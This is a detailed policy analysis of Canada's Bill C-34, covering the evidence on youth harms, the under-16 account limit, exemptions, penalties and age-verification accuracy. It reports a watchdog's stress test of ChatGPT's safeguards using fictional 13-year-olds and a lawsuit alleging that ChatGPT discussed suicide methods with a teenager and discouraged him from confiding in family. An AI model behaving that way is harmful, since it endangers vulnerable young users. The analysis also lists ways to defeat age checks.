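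Haidt and Rausch have good reason to say that such harms are not mere correlations, but their totals are less reliable. They apply Béjar's 13% to 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 and get 5.7 million victims a week, but 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. The rate also comes from Instagram users aged 13 to 15 and may not hold for 10-year-olds or for people on other platforms, though even a fraction of that number would be alarming.

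Some design decisions also help criminals, such as recommending adult strangers to a 13-year-old or letting them message her by default. Changing those designs could protect children who keep their accounts. Removing children's accounts would also prevent this kind of contact, but a determined offender can follow them to a game or a messaging app.

### The government's figures and the doctors' testimony

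The Government of Canada's page *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* cites "studies" without naming them. It gives one precise figure, that one in four people aged 12 to 17 have reported being cyberbullied. It also says that victims of online abuse are much more likely to report poor mental health, including suicidal thoughts, and that police-reported incidents of online child sexual exploitation have risen significantly. These claims rest mostly on data about bullying and crime, and they don't show that ordinary scrolling causes depression. The link between victimisation and suicidal thoughts is a correlation, which could arise if bullies pick on children who are already struggling.

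Doctors and child protection workers described severe harms to children when they spoke to the heritage committee on 19 November, according to CityNews Toronto's *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital safety bill* (2026). Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a pediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, called the spread of social media and chatbots among children "the largest fully unregulated clinical trial manipulating the human brain". She described a 13-year-old girl who nearly died from an overdose after relentless online bullying, and said social media and chatbots had given children detailed information about overdosing. Her hospital has had to set up a clinic for child victims of sexual trafficking.

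Her examples were composites that combined details from different patients, presumably to protect their privacy. They draw on 20 years of practice, and a doctor in her position would notice a new kind of injury long before a research team could publish on it. But she sees the children who end up in hospital, not those who use the same apps without trouble or those whom an online friend talked out of an overdose, so her experience can't show how common the harm is. The Canadian Medical Association, which is campaigning for the bill, relies on the same kind of knowledge when it says physicians are seeing more anxiety, depression and self-harm linked to online platforms.

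Lianna McDonald, who heads the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, told the committee about a boy in Nova Scotia who took his own life after sexual extortion, even though he had told his parents about it. She also said that reports of luring to the centre's tip line quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. The centre's *Get Involved* gives the same figure, a 300% increase. Because the figure counts reports, some of the increase may reflect greater awareness of the tip line, though it would take a remarkable change in reporting habits to explain all of it.

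### Teenagers and chatbots

Chatbots have quickly become common among teenagers. In a Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they did so every day. Just over half had used them for schoolwork, and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). The survey found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for a lasting, human-like relationship. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that only 9% used Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services. Some respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots that they had talked to in a personal way. A third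 said they used companions for social interaction or relationships, which is a better guide to how many might become attached. Both surveys are American, and Canadian habits may differ.

Some researchers pose as teenagers to find out what chatbots tell them. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The group also sent 60 such prompts repeatedly to the underlying model and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. That figure measures how often the safeguards failed under deliberate pressure rather than how often a typical teenager gets a dangerous answer. OpenAI has also since replaced the model. But a teenager in crisis may well ask the same questions, and may be just as persistent.

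Studies of attachment to chatbots, like those on social media, have trouble separating cause from effect. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it (Fang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. In shorter experiments, also with adults, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness. Both results could be true, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term while heavy use makes it worse over time.

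McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 90% of those found it helpful. Finding the advice helpful doesn't mean their mental health improved, but a teenager on a waiting list may have no other source of advice.

The evidence on learning is stronger because it includes experiments with teenagers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with a standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on an exam they took without it, apparently because they had been using it to get answers. A version that gave hints instead improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. Both groups were the same age and used the same underlying model, so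 the difference came from the design, and an age limit would have blocked both versions.

### What a lawsuit can establish

Much of the alarm about chatbots comes from individual deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI replied that he had been suicidal before he started using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether its chatbot had caused his death.

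Such accounts are like case reports in medicine. A doctor's description of one patient's bad reaction to a drug shows that something may be wrong and suggests how it happened, and regulators sometimes act on a handful of these reports. Chat logs are unusually good evidence of this kind because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote. If the quotations in the Raine complaint are accurate, they show that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail badly over a long conversation with a vulnerable teenager. A government could require a company to fix such a failure without waiting for a statistical study.

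No one can tell from the logs whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT, or how often such conversations end in death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die even if the chatbot always answered well. Others may be alive because of something it said, and their cases don't lead to lawsuits. Researchers therefore can't learn from complaints, however many there are, whether chatbots raise or lower the risk overall. They would need to compare similar teenagers who do and don't use chatbots.

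### Does the evidence point to 16?

None of these studies finds a threshold at 16. In Melbourne, the risk was highest at 12 and 13, and Vijayakumar and colleagues grouped ages 14 to 16 together, so their results can't show whether the risk differs between 15 and 16.

Haidt and Rausch support an age limit of 16 with research by Amy Orben and colleagues, who found that social media use predicted lower life satisfaction most clearly for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Taken at face value, this would justify a limit of 14 for girls and 16 for boys. Orben's team also found a sensitive period at 19, but nobody proposes restricting social media at that age. The Melbourne results contradict the pattern for boys, because they show boys' risk peaking at 12 and 13, as it did for girls.

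*Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 just before their country's age limit took effect. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, although the age of first use explained only 3% to 5% of the variation. On average, users had started at 11. Most big platforms already set a minimum age of 13, so enforcing that rule would reach many children in what look like the riskiest years. The limit of 14 that the Canadian government was reportedly considering in January fits this research better than 16 does.

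There are practical arguments for 16. It leaves a margin for children who mature late, it would protect boys like those in Orben's data, and parents may find it easier to refuse if all students in early high school are off social media. Courts don't require scientific certainty for an age limit, and every such limit is somewhat arbitrary. But these are policy judgements, and they apply mainly to the gradual effects of social media on mood. Sexual extortion doesn't become less dangerous at 16. The chatbot cases don't support that age either. Adam Raine was 16 when he died, so the limit that Liberal members voted for in April would not have kept him off ChatGPT.

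## Bill C-34: no social media accounts under 16

Bill C-34 sets the age limit at 16, so changing it would require a new vote in Parliament. The bill leaves most other questions about the account limit to cabinet and the Digital Safety Commission. It names no platforms, and under-16s would keep their accounts until cabinet made regulations specifying which services the limit covers. The Government of Canada says only that it "intends to implement" the minimum age.

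### Which services the limit would cover

In the text that the House of Commons of Canada published at first reading, the account limit applies to a service only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is a social media service, meaning a website or app whose primary purpose is to let users communicate by accessing and sharing content. Users must be able to post to the public, not just to people they have chosen.
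- It is a regulated service. Under section 6, that means it has a "significant number" of users, a figure cabinet would set, or cabinet has designated it because of a significant risk that harmful content is accessible on it.
- Cabinet has named the service, or a class of services that includes it, in a further regulation under section 27.

The bill gives cabinet no criteria for deciding which services to name. Laidlaw suggests that cabinet could leave out a large service that few children use. She expects the limit to cover Instagram, TikTok, Facebook, YouTube, X and similar platforms, and possibly Reddit. The law firm Osler notes in *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) that nobody will know the Act's precise scope until the government circulates draft regulations.

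Geist argues that teenagers will move to services too small to meet the user threshold. Cabinet could respond by designating a smaller service and then naming it, but it would first need to find a significant risk of harmful content there, and teenagers can change apps faster than Cabinet can complete those steps.

### What platforms would have to do

Section 27 requires "adequate age-verification or age-estimation measures" designed to prevent under-16s from having an account. Because the wording covers having an account, not just opening one, platforms would also need to find and close accounts that under-16s already have. The bill doesn't specify what happens to the photos, messages and contacts in them. It places the whole duty on companies, so a 14-year-old who gets around the check and a parent who helps commit no offence under the bill.

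The measures are adequate only if the Commission is satisfied that they are effective. They must also collect personal information only for checking age, protect that information, destroy it afterwards, and meet any further requirements in regulations. Laidlaw thinks "adequate" is a stricter standard than the "reasonable steps" that Australia requires. The two standards may be closer in practice, because section 100 protects a company that can show it exercised due diligence. The bill also does not require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, and a platform could cite this provision if the Commission wanted ID from every adult.

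Under section 28, the Commission could also prescribe specific measures for the services that cabinet names. Section 28 does not repeat the privacy conditions in section 27, but the Commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner before making such a rule.

### What under-16s could still do

Under-16s could still see some content without an account, but how much depends on the platform. YouTube works fairly well for people who haven't signed in, while Instagram shows them very little.

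The limit would therefore reduce some harms more than others. Strangers can't message a child who has no account, and classmates can't gang up in the comments on that child's photos. But a 13-year-old could still spend the evening watching videos without an account, and the platform couldn't apply its restrictions on teenagers' accounts because it wouldn't know who was watching.

Private messaging would remain available too. An app that only lets people write to contacts they have chosen is not a social media service under section 10, and section 11 excludes private messaging features on larger platforms from the bill's duties. It is unclear whether Instagram could give a 15-year-old a messaging-only account. Section 11 suggests it could, but section 27 refers to any account with the service. MPs should settle this, since keeping in touch with friends is one of the main things teenagers would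 lose.

Most online games fall outside the bill's definition of social media because they fail its primary-purpose test. In October, Miller said he might add Roblox and Discord, as Blake reported in *Miller Open to Adding Roblox and Discord to Bill C-34* (2026). In December, he told the committee that gaming had been studied less than social media, according to Collins.

The bill offers a slower way to regulate games. If the minister orders a study and the Commission then reports a significant risk of harm to children, cabinet can create a category of "online services". If Roblox fell into one, it would have to build in child-protection features and publish a digital safety plan, but it could still admit under-16s unless the bill were amended to apply the account limit to it. Discord may already be covered, since its main purpose is communication and anyone can join some of its larger groups.

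Section 11 deals with Miller's worry about private messages by excluding messaging on online services as well. But that exclusion also covers the private chats in which an adult might approach a child, which are a large part of the reason for regulating games.

### From the first day to an exemption

Under section 29, a platform has to apply for an exemption, and the Commission can attach conditions.

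Suppose cabinet names Instagram, and Meta, which owns it, wants to keep the app's younger users. On the day the limit begins, Meta must have age checks in place for Canadian accounts, including those of adults, and under-16s lose their accounts. Meta then applies for an exemption. It might offer to make children's accounts private, block messages from adults they don't know and turn off endless scrolling. The Commission decides whether that is enough and has no deadline for doing so. If it approves the exemption, Instagram can let under-16s back in, on whatever conditions the Commission sets.

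An exemption could come 22 months after under-16s lose their accounts, if the limit starts two months after royal assent, the Commission is ready after 18 months and the application takes another six. Anyone older than about 14 years and two months when the limit starts would turn 16 before then, so for them the temporary restriction would work as an ordinary ban. The wait would be nine months if the limit started six months after royal assent, the Commission was ready after 12 and the decision came three months later.

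An exemption would not necessarily end age checks. Laidlaw points out that a service can't create age-appropriate spaces without knowing which of its users are children. Section 22 also requires regulated services that provide access to pornographic content to check ages, even if they are exempt. This weakens Mantle's complaint about age checks on services that may later be exempt, though an exempt service might be able to use less intrusive checks.

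In *Soft Ban or Hard Verification Requirement?* (2026), Geist argues that the limit could apply to safe services, such as YouTube Kids. YouTube Kids has parental controls and content limits, so it would probably qualify for an exemption, but he expects it to need age checks until it gets one. A service with enough users is regulated, but the account limit applies only if cabinet also names it. Cabinet could leave YouTube Kids off the list, which weakens the example. His argument is stronger for services like Instagram, which would need real changes to become suitable for children.

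### How safe is safe enough?

Under section 29, cabinet "may" set criteria the Commission must consider, and under section 30, the Commission "may" issue guidelines on what counts as adequate safeguards. Neither has to act, so the Commission could decide an application on its own judgement.

Liberals have given different impressions of how demanding the test will be. Miller told the House that the "bar would be quite high", and that MPs could debate whether the regulator or perhaps even the committee should set the standards, according to Geist's *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026). A week earlier, the Liberal MP Vince Gasparro told a public roundtable in Toronto that he hoped "we don't have to ban anything", as Ahmed reported in *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34* (2026). A high bar could avoid bans only if the big platforms improved a great deal before the limit began.

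Section 21 makes it harder to decide which platforms should be exempt from the account limit. It requires every regulated service to include any child-protection features the Commission sets by regulation. If those features were enough for an exemption, any platform that obeyed section 21 would qualify, and the limit would affect only platforms already breaking the law. Otherwise, the Commission would have to specify what platforms must do for 15-year-olds but not for 16-year-olds. It might, for example, require a feed without personalised recommendations, but the bill contains no guidance on this.

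Laidlaw's proposed list for digital safety plans would be more specific. Besides addictive design and recommender systems, it includes "content moderation processes and interactive safeguards", according to Law. According to the government's page on the bill, recommendation algorithms, engagement-based feeds, autoplay and endless scrolling increase young people's exposure to harmful content, but the bill names none of these features. Its most detailed duties for social media deal with seven types of harmful content, and a feed can keep a 13-year-old awake until 2am without showing any of them. The Commission could regulate such feeds under section 21, but the bill's examples of design features are account options for children and parental controls.

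Her amendment would not by itself make exemptions harder to get. Law describes an exemption as the reward for a safety plan that satisfies the Commission, but the bill does not connect the two. A company submits its plan as a report and applies separately for an exemption. If MPs want Instagram to fix its feed before readmitting under-16s, they should put Laidlaw's list into section 29 as well.

### "Ban first, exempt later"

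The government's case for what Hanley called an "earned exemption model" is stronger than its critics allow. Laidlaw explains that regulators usually act after something has gone wrong. They receive a report, investigate, and order a correction or impose a fine, and the company carries on in the meantime. Under C-34, a platform that wants users under 16 would have to satisfy the regulator first, so a company that delays would lose users instead of gaining time. She adds that this assumes platforms will care enough about Canadian teenagers to apply.

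Platforms may also have nobody to apply to for an exemption when the limit takes effect. According to Geist's *The Exemption Illusion* (2026), officials said at a June briefing that the government would name the platforms and bring the limit into force shortly after royal assent, without waiting for a fully working Commission. Until the Commission was running, nobody could set standards for age checks, receive applications or enforce the limit. The Privacy Commissioner's review would also come too late, because the bill requires it for the Commission's rules on age checks but not for cabinet's decision about which platforms to name. Platforms would choose their own methods for the first and biggest round of checks. Geist calls this approach "banning first and exempting later" and doubts whether exemptions will follow at all.

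He also thinks the delay removes the incentive to improve, because by the time platforms can apply, they will already have paid to check most of their users and lost some of them. This is only partly convincing, since platforms can't recover that money but can still win back under-16s, the main reward on offer. The more serious problem is that companies can't redesign their products to meet a standard nobody has written, so much of the first year or more would be wasted.

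The length of the gap is uncertain. Mantle took the government's estimate of 12 to 18 months or more to cover only the regulator and its rules. In *Soft Ban or Hard Verification Requirement?*, Geist describes the estimate as the time needed both to get the Commission partly working and to implement the limit. If so, the gap might be short, but that is hard to reconcile with his report of the briefing. The bill doesn't settle the question, because section 130 lets cabinet start different provisions on different dates. Cabinet could set up the Commission first and start the limit a year later without any amendment.

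The government could also make exemptions available sooner than Geist expects. Until the Commission has a chairperson and two other members, the chairperson alone can use all its powers, including the power to grant exemptions. The government could therefore appoint one person and invite applications within weeks. But this would be a poor way to judge Instagram, because the chairperson would have few staff and possibly no written criteria.

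Under Laidlaw's proposed delay, platforms could apply for exemptions in advance, and those that earned one would never have to remove their younger users. Fewer adults would face age checks. But under-16s would stay on today's platforms for perhaps another year or more, a serious drawback for anyone who shares the fears of the doctors who testified in November. Under the government's plan, however, the age limit would be unenforceable during that year anyway.

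Geist proposes restricting access only on platforms that fail the standards, so if a platform does nothing, its users under 16 can stay until the Commission finds that it has failed. Laidlaw's proposal would remove them automatically. Geist's approach is better for teenagers who use social media without trouble, and it makes age checks the exception. Laidlaw's seems more likely to change how platforms work, because companies would gain nothing by stalling.

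According to Law, Miller gave no sign at committee of whether he would accept Laidlaw's amendment on safety plans, and Conservative MPs didn't ask his officials whether they had a plan for the order problem. The review of the account limit required by section 129 offers little help in the short term, because the minister has up to three years to begin it and then a year after it ends to report to Parliament. Bendayan's resolution had asked for a review within two years.

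### The Commission and its penalties

Cabinet would appoint the Commission's three to five full-time members for terms of up to five years and could dismiss them only for cause. Members could summon witnesses, demand documents, hold hearings and send inspectors. If the Commission had reasonable grounds to believe a platform was breaking the law, it could order the platform to comply and have the order enforced like one from the Federal Court. Cabinet could also charge platforms for some or all of the Commission's costs.

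The Commission could impose a financial penalty for any breach of the Act, including failing to check ages adequately. The maximum is 3% of the company's gross global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater. A court could impose larger fines after a conviction for offences such as defying a Commission order, obstructing an inspector or giving false information.

| Type of case | Maximum | For a company with $100 billion in revenue |
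|---|---|---|
| Violation | Greater of 3% or $10 million | $3 billion |
| Offence, summary conviction | Greater of 4% or $15 million | $4 billion |
| Offence, conviction on indictment | Greater of 5% or $20 million | $5 billion |

The fixed amounts set the maximum penalty for smaller companies. For a company with revenue of $200 million, 3% is $6 million, so the maximum for a violation is $10 million. Once revenue passes about $333 million, the maximum is 3% of revenue. Revenue includes that of the whole corporate group, so the maximum penalty over Instagram would be based on everything Meta earns, including from Facebook and WhatsApp.

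A company that let 14-year-olds keep their accounts would commit a violation but not an offence. It could commit an offence if the Commission ordered it to fix the problem and it refused.

Each day that a violation continues also counts separately, so the maximum penalties would in theory exceed a company's annual revenue after 34 days. The Commission is very unlikely to impose penalties close to that amount, because the bill says they are meant "to promote compliance with this Act and not to punish", and the Commission must consider whether the company can pay.

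Geist expects serious legal challenges if a future Commission tries to punish platforms for failing to meet a standard that did not exist at the time. He is probably right, so platforms could get away with weak checks for the first year or so, before the Commission is ready. But under the daily rule, a platform whose checks were still inadequate once the standard existed would commit a new violation every day.

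### Companies outside Canada

Penalties are easiest to collect from companies with offices, staff or advertising income in Canada. Laidlaw describes a more difficult case, in which a US platform with no Canadian office ignores the limit. The Commission could order it to comply but would have few ways to enforce the order. An American court might refuse to enforce it because of section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Laidlaw doesn't think enforcing an age limit would violate section 230. But a California court relied on that law when it refused to enforce a Canadian order requiring Google to remove search results, even though the Supreme Court of Canada had upheld the order.

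This also limits her argument that exemptions give the regulator power over companies that would ignore a fine. A company has a reason to seek an exemption only if it would otherwise obey the account limit. Meta has a large Canadian business to protect, but a small foreign video site may lose nothing by ignoring the limit.

Canada could order internet providers to block such a site, but C-34 doesn't include that power. Laidlaw considers blocking a last resort because it does so much damage to free expression. She still wants Parliament to address blocking, because judges can order it under their general powers and may not appreciate what is at stake.

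Strict enforcement could also cause trouble with the United States. Most of the platforms that cabinet is likely to name are American, and the penalties are based on their worldwide revenue. Geist mentions in *Taking Stock of Bill C-34* (2026) that he was writing about the bill's trade risks from the start. Canada has backed down on technology policy before. In June 2025 it dropped its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

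Exemptions could also cause disputes between platforms. If the Commission exempted YouTube but not TikTok, YouTube would have Canadian 14-year-olds largely to itself. In Australia, rival platforms called an early exemption for YouTube a "sweetheart deal", and the government withdrew the exemption before the law took effect.

### Can the Commission take an exemption back?

The Government of Canada says a platform must have "established and maintained" its safeguards to get an exemption, but section 29 gives the Commission no express power to withdraw the exemption if the platform later removes them. The bill does grant such powers expressly elsewhere. Section 60, for example, lets the Commission suspend or revoke a research organisation's access to platform data after hearing from the organisation. A platform's lawyers could argue that Parliament would have put a similar power in section 29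 if it had wanted exemptions to be revocable.

The Commission could try to solve the problem itself through the conditions it attaches to exemptions. For example, it could grant them for two years at a time, or make them lapse if a platform starts letting adult strangers message children. If a platform broke its other duties, the Commission could also penalise it without ending its exemption.

Laidlaw wants the bill to settle the question. She worries about a "revolving door" in which a platform is banned, exempted and banned again. That would be miserable for a 14-year-old who lost the same account twice. But if the Commission can't revoke an exemption, a platform has much less reason to behave well after getting one. Letting the Commission revoke an exemption after a warning and a fixed period to fix the problems would solve most of this.

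### One regulator for safety and privacy

Five days after introducing C-34, the government introduced a privacy bill, C-36, that would rename the new regulator the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Digital Policy Alert, *Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*). The Commission would also oversee privacy in the private sector and include a dedicated Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The existing Privacy Commissioner would lose its private-sector role. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), Geist criticises this change for handing privacy to an overloaded body.

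One argument for combining the two jobs is that age checks involve both child safety and personal data, and a single regulator could stop a platform from using one duty as an excuse for neglecting the other. But combining them would give the Commission much more work in the months when platforms were waiting for exemptions.

C-36 would also give the Commission less reason to listen to outside criticism of age checks. C-34 requires the Commission to consult the Privacy Commissioner before issuing guidelines on age checks, and to give reasons if it rejects the advice. At present, the Privacy Commissioner can investigate a platform that mishandles the ID or face scans it collects. C-36 would give that job to the Commission, which would then be judging the results of its own rules.

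## How services would check ages

Platforms that cabinet names would have to put adults with accounts through some kind of age check, because they can't keep out 15-year-olds without checking adults too. Adults might never notice the check. Asking users for a date of birth would stop only children who answer truthfully.

Under Bill C-34, a platform would have to find out whether someone is over 16, which it could often do without learning the person's name. How often depends on the method, which the bill leaves to the platforms unless the Commission prescribes one by regulation. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that an effective limit would almost certainly mean that all Canadians have to prove their identity to use social media, which is more than the bill requires.

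### Documents, faces, histories and signals

Before Australia's age limit took effect, its government paid for a trial of more than 60 age-check technologies from 48 companies, according to *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. That trial and tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provide much of the public evidence on how well age checks work.

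A service can check a user's **identity documents**. The user photographs a passport or driver's licence, and software checks that it looks genuine, reads the date of birth and usually compares the photo with a live selfie. The system then compares the verified date of birth with today's date, as the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* describes. If the document is real and belongs to the user, the check gives an exact age. But this method collects the most information, including a name, a document number, a photo and often a home address. A 15-year-old can borrow an older brother's licence, and if the platform asks for a selfie, the brother can take it for him. The method also shuts out people without suitable ID, which is a bigger problem for 16-year-olds than for 40-year-olds.

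In **face estimation**, the user takes a selfie, and a model trained on the faces of people of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. The system usually reports to the platform only whether the user seems to be over the limit, then deletes the image. It doesn't need to identify the user, and some versions run entirely on the user's phone. In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), based on more than 27,000 face tests, the best systems were off by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average.

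A child can get around a face check with somebody else's face, a mask or a deepfake. In July 2025, people in Britain got past Discord's check by showing it a video game character. Companies are working on defences. NIST's accuracy figures don't cover disguises or fakes, so they apply only to users who don't try to fool the check.

**Account history and behaviour.** Laidlaw says she has been on Facebook since 2007, long enough to show that she is over 16. Weaker clues include what a user watches, who their friends are and whether somebody wished them a happy 13th birthday last year. The Australian trial calls this "age inference" and treats it as separate from estimation, while Laidlaw counts behavioural clues as estimation, one of the two methods that C-34 permits. The user doesn't have to do anything. Accuracy ranges from near certainty for a very old account to guesswork for a new one.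 NIST doesn't test this method. A child can get around it by using a parent's account.

Age inference needs no new documents or photos, but it works best for companies that already track their users closely. A platform that collects little data about its users would have to ask a larger share of them for a selfie or a passport.

**Signals from a device, app store or third party.** A parent who sets up a child's phone enters a date of birth, and the phone or app store can then send each app the child's age range. A mobile carrier may know that a customer is an adult. An independent company can also check someone's age once and issue a digital token that confirms only that they are over 16, so the platform never sees a document. A device signal is only as accurate as the date somebody typed in, and a child can avoid it by using the family laptop. Tokens could be the most private option if the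 company that issues them can't see where people use them. But they require a reliable initial age check, and the Age Check Certification Scheme considers face estimates too uncertain for this.

Users can also try to avoid all of these checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. In Australia, common tactics have included fake accounts, private browsers and other people's accounts, according to Laidlaw.

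### Trying the least intrusive check first

Laidlaw argues that a platform shouldn't start by asking for ID. She points to Australia's "waterfall", in which a platform tries the least intrusive check first and moves on to a more intrusive one only if the result is inconclusive.

In a typical version, the platform looks at the account's history and accepts anyone who is clearly an adult. It asks the rest for a selfie. Those who look well over 16 pass, and the others have to show a document proving their age or lose the account.

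Face estimation could easily put a 15-year-old at 16 and a half, so platforms set a pass mark above the legal limit. The gap between the two is called a buffer. The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect face estimation to enforce an exact age without either a margin of error or a buffer. With a buffer, the system will wrongly turn away some people who are old enough, and they will need another way to prove their age.

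The rules for moving from one step to the next therefore determine how many people have to show ID. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* found that the multi-step systems it examined protected privacy strongly, but concluded that these rules would benefit from clearer standards and guidance. C-34 contains no such rules and doesn't require platforms to try the least intrusive check first, though the Commission could add both by regulation.

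### What the error rates mean for 100,000 users

The most detailed figures for children come from *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024; August 2025 version). They tested algorithms that estimate age from photos of faces, using pictures from visa applications in Mexico, including about 97,600 of 15-year-olds. An algorithm from the British company Yoti had the lowest average error at that age, 1.85 years. Its average error was 2.02 years at 16 and 2.23 at 17. The worst algorithm missed the age of 15-year-olds by more than 11 years.

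Suppose a platform has 100,000 Canadian users, with 2,000 at each age from 13 to 24 and 76,000 who are 25 or older. It scans every face and asks anyone below the pass mark for a document. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The age mix is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.
- Errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, and every user is halfway between birthdays.
- The algorithm is as accurate as Yoti's for teenagers. For ages 18 to 24 its average error is 2.6 years, which is NIST's figure for a different company's algorithm on visa photos.
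- Everyone aged 25 or older passes, and nobody cheats.

If the system's errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average error, so an average error of 1.85 years means a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. A user aged 15 and a half is about a fifth of a standard deviation below the limit of 16, so the system has a 41% chance of estimating their age as 16 or over.

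| Group | Pass mark of 16 | Pass mark of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-olds who get in (of 2,000) | 830 | 280 |
| 13- and 14-year-olds who get in (of 4,000) | 760 | 155 |
| 16- and 17-year-olds refused unless they show a document (of 4,000) | 1,430 | 2,590 |
| Adults who must show a document (of 90,000) | 1,060 | 2,550 |

With a pass mark of 16, the check stops only slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds. A better algorithm wouldn't help much. With an average error of 1.4 years, in line with the best systems in the Australian trial, about 780 of them would still get in. Raising the pass mark to 18 would cut the number much further, to 280, or to about 150 with the better algorithm.

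The burden falls mostly on 16- and 17-year-olds. With a pass mark of 18, nearly two-thirds of them would have to show a document to use a service they are legally old enough for, and those without one could not use it.

All 90,000 adults would have to take a selfie, and fewer than 3% of them, all under 25, would also have to show a document. Checking account history first would reduce both numbers. If that check cleared 80% of adults at every age and no children, 18,000 adults would need a selfie and about 510 a document. The 80% is a guess, and the 510 is probably too low because young adults, who look closest to 16, also have shorter account histories.

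At these percentages, if a platform had 20 million adult users in Canada with the same age mix, between 110,000 and 570,000 of them would have to show ID, depending on whether the platform checked account histories first.

Real results would differ from the example. NIST found that 42% of Yoti's estimates for 15-year-olds were within a year of the truth, compared with 33% under the bell curve, so real errors seem to be more tightly bunched, with some large misses. Phone selfies taken in a dark bedroom are also likely to be worse than visa photos. Teenagers can also try again. If a 15-year-old has a 14% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is more than a third. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the system tends to make similar mistakes about the same face. Some algorithms overestimated people's ages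 more when they wore glasses, and teenagers might use this to pass.

NIST found that accuracy varied with sex and region of birth, and the Australian trial found some systems less accurate for non-white users and for women and girls near the age limit. The trial also found too few Indigenous people in the data used to train the systems. If the same is true in Canada, some groups would have to show ID more often than others. C-34 requires the Commission to consider equality rights and the needs of Indigenous peoples when it makes rules, which would give it grounds to demand test results for each group.

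The newest age estimation algorithms had lower errors in NIST's May 2026 results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In a test for an age limit of 18 with a pass mark of 25, the best algorithm wrongly put 1.7% of minors over 25. That pass mark would suit a pornography site better than a social network, because the seven-year buffer sends a large share of users in their early twenties to the document check.

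### The Discord breach

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed a breach involving a customer support contractor. The attackers may have obtained photos of government IDs that about 70,000 users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

The breach therefore affected the last step, where a person had to look at a document because the automatic check had failed or the user disputed the result. A waterfall makes that step less common but doesn't remove it.

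C-34 would require platforms to destroy personal information once the check is complete. If Discord's contractor had deleted each ID as soon as it decided the appeal, the attackers would have found only the IDs from appeals still open. But it isn't clear whether a check is "completed" when the platform makes its decision or when the user can no longer appeal. The Commission could settle this by setting a deadline in hours or days.

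### Does the method matter more than the check?

OpenMedia wants MPs to drop the age checks. Its executive director, Matt Hatfield, told the heritage committee on 17 November that privacy-respecting age verification was at too early a stage, Schuler reported. If MPs keep the checks, OpenMedia wants them to allow only methods that the Privacy Commissioner has evaluated and approved. The law firm Blakes warns that platforms may need intrusive tools to check ages, which could conflict with data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs.

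Laidlaw thinks the debate has become too simple, with one side treating any age check as an unjustifiable invasion of privacy. She points out that many platforms already check ages, and her main concern is that they use the most private and secure method that works. She argues that an inaccurate method is sometimes the best one, because it protects privacy while still identifying most children.

The worked example gives her some support. Lowering the pass mark from 18 to 16 spares about 1,500 adults and 1,200 older teenagers from having to show a document. But it also lets in nearly four times as many under-16s, about 1,590 of 6,000 instead of 435. OpenMedia could fairly reply that a weaker check offers less protection to justify scanning everyone's face.

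Laidlaw's position also doesn't fit easily with the bill. C-34 requires checks to be "effective", and a platform facing a penalty of 3% of its worldwide revenue is likely to raise the pass mark and ask more people for ID. The bill's protection against unreasonable limits on expression gives platforms a reason not to do this, but it doesn't mention privacy. If MPs agree with Laidlaw, they could require platforms to use the least intrusive method that is reasonably effective.

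### The privacy rules in the bill

Section 27 of the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) lets platforms use the information they collect only for checking age, and requires them to protect it and then destroy it. Section 22 sets the same conditions for services that provide access to pornography.

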